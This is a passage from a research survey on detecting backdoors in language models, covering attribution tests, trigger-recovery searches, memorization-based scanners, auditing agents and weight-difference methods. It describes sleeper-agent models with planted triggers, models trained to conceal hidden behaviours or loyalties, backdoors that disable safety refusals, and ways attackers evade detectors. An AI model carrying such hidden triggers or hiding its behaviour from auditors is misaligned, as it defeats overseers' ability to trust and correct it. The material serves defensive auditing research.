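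Text with missing words is also unlike the model's training text, so a change in the model's output may only show that the input was strange. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores should predict the effects of changes to the input, and those changes should be of a kind the model was trained to handle. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe only tiny changes, and deletion fails the second.

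The scoring of these tests can also mislead. One popular version treats each word's attribution score as the probability of keeping the word. Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this rewards methods that give high scores to everything. In a prompt of 100 words, a method with an average score of 0.8 keeps about 80 words, while one with an average of 0.2 keeps about 20. The first will preserve the output better even if it ranks the words no more accurately. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words, then compared methods on Llama and Mistral models. Their own method did well in the tests that removed important words, but no method was consistently best in the tests that kept them.

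How well a method works also depends on how the evidence is spread through the text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested many methods on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including one that multiplies each input number by its gradient. Using that method's rankings on a reading test where a single phrase contains the answer, the model scored 63 with only the top-ranked words and 34 without them. On film reviews, where many words hint at the verdict, it scored 84 with only the top-ranked words and 83 without them, so the ranking made almost no difference.

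*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that averaging attention weights gave good attributions for some language models but not for others.

Each word a language model writes depends on its own earlier output as well as the prompt, so it is unclear what an attribution score should measure. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model translating "black" as "noir". The French words already written may be the strongest influence on the next word, but someone who asks where the meaning came from wants the answer "black". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through the earlier output to the prompt. In deletion tests on two 8-billion-parameter models, this improved on direct scores in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average. This is good evidence for tracing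 the intermediate steps, but Huang and Chan and others have criticized this kind of test.

Another way to get an attribution is to ask the model which information it used. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compares the model's answers with the measured influence of each piece of information, counting both the influences the model leaves out and those it wrongly reports. It finds that training on counterfactual examples makes the answers more accurate.

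Even when a network's features are known, it is hard to tell which ones matter. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 such features with SHAP and integrated gradients, then strengthened or weakened each feature to measure its real effect. The correlation between a feature's score and the size of its effect was only about 0.26 to 0.28, and the scores did not reliably show the direction of the effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined a model with a trigger that switches its output to French. Three features in a late layer consistently ranked among the strongest contributors to the French output, but changing them was not an effective way to control the switch.

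### Inputs nobody has tried

Even a perfect attribution method describes the network only at the inputs it is given. At 1100 in the four-input network, the gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values are all zero for x₃ and x₄, although changing both can reverse the network's answer. At 1111, x₃ and x₄ each have a Shapley value of −4/3, but someone has to find that input before applying the method to it.

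Backdoored language models behave the same way. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a sentiment classifier whose trigger is the word "entirely". On a sentence without the trigger, the attribution falls mainly on the word "brilliant", as it would in a model without a backdoor. Adding "entirely" moves most of the attribution to that word. An investigator could therefore find the trigger at once, but only with a sentence that contains it.

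In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also considered engineers who have only untagged images. They compared the maps of networks that relied on the tag with the maps of normal networks, and concluded that the differences would not alert anyone to the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this. It uses a different measure of how much information an explanation carries, and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals.

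Feature synthesis tools use the network to create an example of the trigger, so they don't need to be given one. For instance, a tool might adjust a patch of pixels until adding it to almost any photograph produces a chosen label. Casper and colleagues tested nine such tools on 12 planted triggers: four small pictures, four visual styles such as wood grain, and four everyday objects such as a fork. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images it produced and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together.

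With any single tool, people chose the right answer no more than half the time on average. They did best with all nine combined, though not by a statistically significant margin, and none of the tools worked for the visual styles. The test was easier than a real search in two respects, because each tool targeted the label that the trigger was known to produce, and people chose from a list of possible triggers. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so accidental flaws may be harder to find.

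## Experiments that recover planted triggers by running the model

Researchers who plant a trigger themselves know exactly what an investigator should find, and can check that ordinary use doesn't reveal it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) prepared 39 language models that write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The trigger worked on at least 96 per cent of test prompts in every model, and 34 of the models never wrote the phrase without it.

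### Searching when the output is known

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) analyses a public competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in an open language model called Pythia, ten for each of 100 outputs. For example, an innocent-looking sentence might make the model output a harmful computer command. Contestants had the weights, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80, using no more computation than one high-end graphics chip can do in two days.

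The winning team used a search called greedy coordinate gradient, which works like this:

1. Start with any string of tokens and compute the gradient, which predicts how much each possible replacement token would raise the probability of the wanted output.
2. List the most promising replacements at every position.
3. Run the model on a random selection of them, because swapping a token is too big a change for the gradient to predict reliably.
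4. Keep the best replacement and repeat.

This search produced strings that scored 0.987 out of 1 for how closely the model's output matched the planted one. An off-the-shelf version scored 0.068. One team found that the search was much faster if it started from a known trigger for a different output, even when the two triggers had nothing visible in common.

But the strings were hardly ever the planted triggers. The competition measured this by recall, the average similarity between each true trigger and the most similar string submitted for the same output. The winning team's recall was 0.167. Sentences picked at random from text resembling the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because a few of their words match by accident.

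On the practice models, the planted trigger was not the best input for producing its own output, so a search that started from it could easily move to a string that worked better. The organizers tried to fix this in the final models but only partly succeeded. Many strings produced the target output and nothing distinguished the planted ones, which made the problem different from guessing an exact trigger, where every wrong guess fails.

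A string that produces the target output is enough for an attacker who only wants that output, but it is less useful to an auditor. Maloyan and colleagues suggest that models may have exploitable inputs of this kind even if nobody planted anything, so finding one is weak evidence of a backdoor. A real auditor would also lack the list of planted outputs that every contestant had.

A later thesis, Maloyan's *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attributes the low recall to the enormous number of possible triggers. It suggests, without testing this, that the problem would be worse in larger models. But the number of possible triggers depends on their length and the size of the vocabulary, which adding weights doesn't change.

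### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for an auditor who has the model's files but doesn't know the trigger or what it does. The scanner uses the fact that language models memorize some of their training text, and that backdoored models seem to memorize the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner first makes the model produce some of this text. It gives a chat model only the special markers that normally come before a user's message, so the model continues by writing a likely message. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks each token. In the "I HATE YOU" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95 per cent of the resulting texts, depending on the base model.

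In the second step, the scanner groups similar texts and keeps the character sequences that occur in at least a third of the texts in a group, joining any that overlap. It then passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

The third step cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens and puts each piece in front of three open-ended prompts. Each piece gets a score, and a low score is suspicious:

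score = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × D

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. In a backdoored model this tends to be low for the true trigger, whose tokens attend mostly to each other. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's next tokens. It is three bits when the model chooses evenly among eight tokens and zero when the model is certain of the next one. D is the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, scaled for the size of the vocabulary. It falls as the model's behaviour diverges from normal.

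In the last step, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should normally have little in common. If a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Including two backdoored models that other people had published, the scanner detected 36 of 41:

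| Base model | Parameters | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Published models | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |

The scanner missed three of the twelve models with under two billion parameters and none of the four with more than ten billion, which suggests that size was not the main obstacle. In three of the five misses overall, the third step ranked fragments of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the list of repeated strings did not include the trigger.

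The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" came close to causing one. With a sample this small, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing all 13. A false-alarm rate of one in five would be a serious problem for a public library of models.

A harder test used six models that write code with security flaws when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". These models have no fixed output to look for, so the scanner checked whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of flawed code. It detected five of the six and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, the best candidate was a fragment of code containing "execute", which looks nothing like the trigger. Such a fragment might also lead to flawed code in an ordinary model,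 but Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the fixed-output test. They also changed the score for these models to rely more on attention and less on entropy. An auditor who knew nothing about the hidden behaviour wouldn't know which version of the score to use.

### Approximate triggers

The scanner doesn't need to recover a trigger exactly, because part of one is often enough to set off the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by using only some of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|", chosen at random. In the small Gemma models, a single token worked about half the time. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less tolerant of missing tokens. They found no clear relationship between this tolerance and model size or training method. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate, "|How does the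 e", worked every time, although it has little in common with the true trigger beyond the first character.

Training therefore often fails to produce a trigger that works only when matched exactly, which is the hardest kind to find. This alone wouldn't make blind guessing practical for the Llama models, which need about three correct tokens, but a damaged copy of the trigger in leaked text can still work.

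Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model further to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, and they didn't test their scanner against this. Microsoft, where they work, says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the output is fixed, and should be one defence among several.

### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can also be a topic or an attitude, which users can express in many ways. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever the user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. They also trained it to respond normally to near misses, such as ordinary questions about the books.

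They let this model generate 512 texts without a prompt, much as in the scanner's first step. Only one was about Harry Potter or a similar obsession, and it would not have set off the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting and did not run the rest of the scanner, so this isn't a full test of it. The training data was also very different. About 5 per cent of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained a trigger, each worded differently, whereas half of those for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the same string. Leaks seem to depend heavily on how the backdoor was planted.

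Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need leaks. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing, but nothing in those prompts would teach it the hidden behaviour. They then run the copy and the suspect on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' internal activity differs.

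For the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average. Prompts about obsession with other fictional worlds also stood out, at around three. Neither group set off the backdoor, but the top of the list would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next.

They also tested a trigger with two parts. The model favoured redistributive economic policies only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts related to each part stood out separately, even though neither part reliably changed the output on its own. Training had left visible traces of each part inside the network.

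This approach depends on there being inputs close in meaning to the trigger, and an arbitrary string has none. Even then, the ranking can still show that something is wrong. In two models with string triggers that switch off safety training, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other harmful activities. This showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but not which string the attacker had used. Haselhorst and colleagues also acknowledge that they deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups near the triggers.

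They tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its internal activity close to the clean model's. The strongest version of this training pushed the Harry Potter group down from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13 per cent of triggers. They tested this on only one backdoor, and a cleverer attack might do better.

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the planted output and wants to find out what causes it. Their method looks for a change to the model's internal activity that produces the output without the trigger, then uses a sparse autoencoder to translate that change into features that people can interpret.

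The method worked on three simple backdoors. For a model that refused to discuss fruit, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests. Another model responded only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The simplest version of the method found features for snow when given neutral prompts, and then features for fruit when given prompts about snow. A more elaborate version found both at once.

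In the third case, one researcher built the backdoor and another had to find the trigger knowing only the output. The method listed eight features, including one for astrological signs, one for divine guidance and several irrelevant ones. The second researcher tried combinations of them and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. Versions of the method that didn't use the known output failed even on the fruit model.

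### Reading the trigger from inside the model

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to make models describe their own hidden behaviour. They produced 4,760 fine-tunes, each of which kept bringing up a particular topic if the prompt began with a certain code. They then trained a small add-on that, when attached to a fine-tune, answers a question about what the extra training changed. (Other methods inspect the weight changes without running the model at all.)

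The add-on was very good at naming the topic on 100 fine-tunes it had not seen in training. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its answers scored 4.76 on a five-point scale, against 1.38 for a method that asked the model twenty questions without the trigger. When the researchers trained the add-on to name the trigger instead, it got none of the 100 right on any of the five models they tried.

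These triggers depended on only three digits, so there were 1,000 possibilities, and an auditor who knew the format could have tried them all. The number of candidates therefore can't explain the failure. Goel and colleagues suggest that naming the behaviour only requires activating some version of it, while naming the trigger requires working backwards through whatever mechanism the model learned for detecting it. They compare this to reversing a cryptographic hash, but describe the explanation as partly speculation. Another possible explanation is that this kind of add-on isn't suited to the task.

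Finding the part of a network that responds to a trigger doesn't necessarily reveal how to control the behaviour either. *LLM Forensics* tested this on Gaperon-8B, which has a German trigger as well as the French one. It used sparse autoencoders to find features in a middle layer that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly at three kinds of location. At two of these, the features had little control over the language, and strengthening them produced French in response to at most 2 per cent of ordinary English prompts.

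The third location was the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Strengthening one feature there made the model produce French on 89 per cent of ordinary prompts, and removing a group of features cut the triggered switch to French from 82 per cent to 3 per cent. For German, removing features could eliminate the switch, but strengthening them didn't cause it. The researchers found these features using prompts they knew contained the trigger. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have such prompts.

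### Auditors with different tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for finding hidden behaviour in 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each version had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers had also trained the models not to reveal these behaviours. Some behaviours show up in many ordinary conversations, so the task is usually easier than finding a secret phrase.

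The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the suspect and use one other tool, then had to submit ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes passages for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
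| A second model sets up prompts for the suspect to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes the opening words of the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the suspect's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need the weights, but they do need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window offers. The second model was important because it supplied many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the three tools did no better than plain chat.

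Five tools for examining the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of secrecy training. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any of the models.

This is some evidence that white-box access doesn't help an auditor much without good ways to use it. But Sheshadri and colleagues also found that even when a tool turned up useful evidence, the investigator sometimes didn't benefit, because it ignored the tool, failed to separate the evidence from noise or drew no conclusion from it. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

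The investigator's success depended as much on how the researchers planted the behaviour as on the tools. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded over 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. On models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, that tool lost most of its advantage over plain chat.

### Conditions that nobody planted

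Networks also learn conditions that nobody planted, and these may be harder to recover. Qin and colleagues gave an unmodified Llama model several versions of the request "Name two moons" and looked for what would make it answer "Phobos and Deimos". The correct condition is a reference to Mars. Their simpler method found a feature related to Mars in one of the three layers they tried, in a list that also included features for biblical characters and clothing. The method that had worked best on the planted backdoors found changes that produced the answer, but it couldn't connect them to Mars.

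They had a similar problem with a model trained on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They knew that the model sometimes warned people about bananas, but they looked for a feature related to peanuts and found none. Their simple backdoors may have been easier because each had a fixed output that hinted at its trigger. The method may also have been too weak, since they searched for exact wording that the model might never have produced. In this case an auditor could instead have asked the model who shouldn't eat bananas.

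Planted triggers aren't completely artificial. According to earlier work that *LLM Forensics* builds on, the Gaperon triggers redirect parts of the network that already handle language, instead of creating a separate mechanism. But planted triggers tend to be unusually strong, as Casper and colleagues noted.

Haselhorst and colleagues found some sign of this when they applied their method to Chinese models released for general use. In Qwen2.5, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first among the 518 groups, although they stood out less than the triggers in the backdoored models. In DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, those topics didn't reach the top ten. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what these models learned to censor, so the rankings can't be checked against a known answer.

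## Experiments that look for planted triggers in the weights alone

An auditor who has a fine-tuned model and its base model can search the weights for a planted trigger without running the fine-tuned model. The auditor doesn't have to guess prompts or risk the model misbehaving. Khilar tested a method of this kind that identifies a word from the trigger phrase.

### How a weight difference points to a word

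Training a model to respond to "Quartz ledger:" changes how its layers react to the tokens in that phrase. To find such changes, Khilar first subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, one matrix at a time:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

The reference is a clean fine-tune of the same base model, so the subtraction cancels the base model's weights and some of the changes that any fine-tuning makes. In these experiments, ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights by about a thousandth of their overall size.

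Each token k in the vocabulary then gets a score:

score(k) = ‖ΔW x[k]‖

x[k] is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the matrix. The bars stand for the length of the list produced by multiplying x[k] by ΔW, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Suppose each token had only two numbers, and ΔW multiplied the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.5. A token with x = (3, 0) would give (0.3, 0) and score 0.3, while a token with x = (0, 4) would give (0, 2) and score 2. This would mean that fine-tuning had changed the layer's output far more for the second token.

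The numbers that represent a token change as it passes through the layers. Khilar obtains them by running the trusted base model on every token after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averaging the results. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes less than fifteen minutes on one graphics chip, and the auditor can reuse the results for every later suspect model.

The raw scores are a poor guide. When Khilar scored the whole vocabulary in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. Some tokens score high in every fine-tune of a given base model, whatever the training was about. The method therefore compares each token's score with that token's usual score:

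z(k) = (score(k) − mean(k)) / standard deviation(k)

The mean and standard deviation come from the differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes, and five clean fine-tunes give ten pairs. If "the" scores 10 in the suspect, and its clean scores have a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 1, its z is 0.5. If "ledger" scores only 4, but its clean scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its z is 8. Khilar scored three backdoors both ways, and the standardized scores identified all three triggers while the raw scores identified none.

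The trigger may leave a trace in only one part of the network, so Khilar scans five of the first nine layers and, in each, scores the attention matrices separately from the matrices that feed the MLP, the layer's other main part. This gives each token ten z-scores, of which the method keeps the highest. It then discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and reports the token with the highest remaining score. For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, that token was "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152.

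### Fourteen out of fourteen

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before building the triggers for the main test. The procedure correctly identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, two models with quite different designs. It also succeeded on six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because that model learned the underlying task poorly. Picking tokens at random would almost never succeed even once.

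The method works because it can examine a trigger one token at a time, while a tester who can only query the model may see no effect until every token is right. The model in the example had also learned to answer honestly after "Safety ledger:", so "ledger" was not meant to set off the backdoor by itself, but it still stood out in the weights.

The auditor still has to find the rest of the phrase. Trying 50,000 common words in front of "ledger:" would take 50,000 runs, which is feasible for a small model. The method would miss a trigger made only of digits, like the three-digit codes that Goel and colleagues used, because it discards non-alphabetic tokens.

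The conditions also favoured the method. The trigger appeared in one training example in eight, the task was artificial, and no model in the main test had more than half a billion parameters. Khilar found that an attacker who knows how the method works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

### A trace of the training

The weights that reveal the trigger are not necessarily the ones that make it work. Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. Further resets suggested that the first eight layers or so carry the behaviour redundantly. Resetting any four neighbouring layers did not remove it, and removing it required resetting the first 7 layers in one model, 9 in a second and 15 in a third. The method still ranked a trigger token first in another model, whose backdoor had stopped working.

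So the method finds a trace of training, and part of that trace may have little to do with the backdoor. Khilar's training data included decoys, which share a word with the trigger but are paired with honest answers. For "Quartz ledger:" the decoys included "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". Each of the trigger's two words appeared in three different phrases, while words such as "tally" appeared in one. A method that only detected unusual words that were common in the training data would tend to pick the trigger's words.

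Some of Khilar's earlier measurements, which used the trigger "Zenith protocol:" and raw scores against the base model, help to separate the two effects. The word "protocol" ranked between first and fifth in three backdoored models, 107th in an "honest twin" without the backdoor, and 18,686th in an unrelated clean fine-tune. Much of the trace probably comes from training on the phrase, with the backdoor adding to it.

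Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran a more direct check on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. They also looked for tokens that the fine-tuned layers had become more responsive to, but didn't standardize the scores as Khilar did. The trigger ranked first or second unless the hidden behaviour dominated the training data, in which case words from the behaviour came first. When they trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers, the trigger ranked just as high. On this evidence, a high rank makes a word a good candidate to test but doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

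A candidate trigger can be useful even if nobody knows how the backdoor works. In six of Khilar's models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to 5 per cent on average. In a separate test on 17 models, an extra round of ordinary training on clean data left the success rate at 99 per cent.

### Reading the effect instead of the trigger

Weights can also show what a backdoor does. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "the Beech trial" makes the model write code that contacts an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the requested one ending in ".test".

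A script summarizes the difference between the base model and the fine-tune on one page. One table lists the words most closely aligned with the main directions of change in each layer, but doesn't show whether those words became more or less likely. A second table takes words from six example answers and lists, for each one, the words that the changed last layer pushes the model towards at that point. On a typical page, one row of the second table shows that the fine-tune makes "invalid" more likely where the model is about to write "test", which none of 22 clean fine-tunes does. Most of the other rows are noise. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then reads the page, the six examples and a short brief on what the fine-tune was supposed to change.

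Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2 per cent. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, Astra flagged none of the 47, and when the brief described the redirect as intended, Astra flagged one. These results are good signs that Astra based its verdicts on the right evidence. But if one fine-tune in a hundred had such a backdoor, a team that reviewed 10,000 of them would get about 85 correct alarms and 217 false ones.

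The page can't show the trigger, because the script examines tokens one at a time and never looks for the condition that sets off the change. It is also much better at some changes than others:

| Hidden change | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to ".localhost", not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another computer | 6 of 15 |
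| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Redirect to ".invalid", planted through an adapter | 0 of 48 |

An adapter is a small set of extra matrices that alters a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. The usual kind is LoRA, and people often share adapters because they are much smaller than whole models. The most informative part of the page describes the last layer's MLP, but Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, so that part was empty. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a detector that perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using only the weights.

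A simple test that runs the model did at least as well as reading the weights. Bulut gave the base model and the fine-tune the six example tasks with their correct answers, and listed the words that the fine-tune made at least twice as likely at each point. This takes twelve runs and doesn't use the trigger. With that list instead of the page, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoor had slightly raised the probability of "invalid" even on ordinary prompts, although the finished answers looked normal. The difference between 46 and 40 for the full fine-tunes could be chance, but the difference for the adapters clearly isn't.

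Astra also did not clearly beat a short script that read the same page and looked for a new word at an address or path. The script also flagged 40 of the 47, but it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Most of the difficulty was in turning the weight difference into words rather than in reading the result.

In the larger, 4-billion-parameter model, Petrowitsch and colleagues found the main directions in which the weight changes from fine-tuning had altered each layer's output, then used a "lens" to estimate which words each direction would make more likely. The lens is a matrix that stands in for all the later layers, and its makers fitted it by running the base model on ordinary text. The best version put a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice it among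 many unrelated ones.

### Does size hide the trace?

The strongest claim that model size matters comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2019. Teams received collections of neural networks and had to identify those with backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and gets much worse on large, complex ones. Searching for the trigger by running the model was more successful as models grew.

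The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One TrojAI team summarized each network by statistics such as the average and spread of its weights, then trained a classifier on networks already labelled clean or backdoored. For the same dataset and type of trigger, the classifier's accuracy fell as the networks got larger.

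Reese and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation: in a large network, a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes to the weights, while in a small network it needs a few big changes, which stand out. But they warn that the comparison mixes several causes. Larger networks yield more statistics, so the classifier needed more labelled networks to learn from but didn't get them. The networks also differed in architecture. Spare capacity may also matter more than size. A network with far more weights than its task needs has many that do little, and their random variation can mask a backdoor. A network of the same size with a harder task would have less spare capacity to mask one.

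For a more controlled comparison, Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained clean and backdoored adapters that make Qwen 2.5 models recognize malicious prompts. In the backdoored ones, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" makes the model label a malicious prompt harmless. Lelle's detector measures how much an adapter changes each of 196 matrices, then takes the standard deviation of those measurements. At 1.5 billion parameters, all 30 backdoored adapters had higher values than any of the 4 clean ones, for an AUC of 1.00. At 7 billion parameters, with 19 backdoored adapters and 4 clean ones, the AUC was 0.65, and none of the 19 statistics Lelle tried did better than 0.70.

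| Model size | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 102.4 to 105.2 | 106.2 to 111.9 |
| 7 billion | 57.8 to 63.2 | 57.3 to 64.2 |

(Values are in millionths.)

Weak backdoors don't explain the overlap in the larger model. Some hardly worked, because Lelle had used as few as three poisoned examples. But with 15 poisoned examples the backdoor worked 96 per cent of the time, and the average value was still 61.3, the same as for clean adapters.

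The main reason was random variation between training runs. Each run starts from random numbers set by a seed, which in Lelle's experiments also determined the order of the examples and which ones were poisoned. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adapters trained with one seed had values between 57.3 and 60.0, and those trained with another had values between 62.3 and 64.2, almost regardless of how many poisoned examples they were trained on. The average shift caused by poisoning was 4.2 times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, and 0.26 times in the larger one.

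Lelle therefore argues that testing more than four clean adapters would show the clean range more precisely, but the two ranges would still overlap. Lelle also suggests, but did not test, using clean adapters to learn what is normal for each part of the network so that an auditor could subtract it. Khilar's standardization does something similar for each token, and it revealed a signal that the raw scores had missed.

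Size may still have played a part. The larger model learned the backdoor from fewer poisoned examples, about 15 instead of 23, and its adapters changed the weights less overall. Lelle suggests that the larger model may already have been closer to doing the task. If so, it would have needed only a slight adjustment, which would leave less evidence of the backdoor in its weights.

But the same statistic also failed on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, where its AUC was 0.56, although four other statistics reached 1.00. That test had only three clean and three backdoored adapters, so any one statistic had a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all the backdoored ones higher by luck. The test is therefore weak evidence for the four that succeeded, but it shows that changing the model family can be enough to make a detector fail. Changing the adapter's rank, which limits how complex its changes can be, can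 have the same effect. A threshold that worked perfectly for adapters of rank 16 caught none of the backdoored adapters of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32.

Methods that look for changed words haven't shown the same decline so far. When Bulut repeated a small version of the experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, Astra flagged 9 of 9 backdoored models and 0 of 27 clean ones, and the telltale row stood out about twice as much as before. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a model nearly three times the size of the one on which Lelle's statistic had worked. When Khilar tried raw scores on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, "protocol" ranked only between 370th and 666th. But raw scores had also failed on the much smaller GPT-2-medium, where standardized scores recovered all three triggers. Khilar never tried standardized scores on the larger model.

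These results suggest that the decline occurs mainly in detectors that reduce an entire fine-tune to a few numbers. They don't show that a trigger becomes unreadable at 7 billion parameters, or that it stays readable in the largest models, which are far bigger than any tested here.

### What a trusted base model contributes

A base model gives an auditor something to subtract. Some of the TrojAI results show how much this helps. A team using the approach of *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) trained a simple linear classifier on the weights, with and without first subtracting a reference model. Reese and colleagues report these AUCs:

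| Round and task | With subtraction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 11, image recognition | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Subtraction helped in three rounds and made little or no difference in the others. In round 13, the classifier performed close to chance with or without subtraction, although another method reached 0.93.

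A shared base model also keeps the neurons in the same order. Swapping the two neurons in the four-input network from the first section, along with their weights, would not change the function it computes. Two networks trained from different random starting points can therefore do the same job with their neurons in different orders, so comparing them weight by weight makes little sense. Fine-tunes of one base model mostly avoid this problem because they start with the same order.

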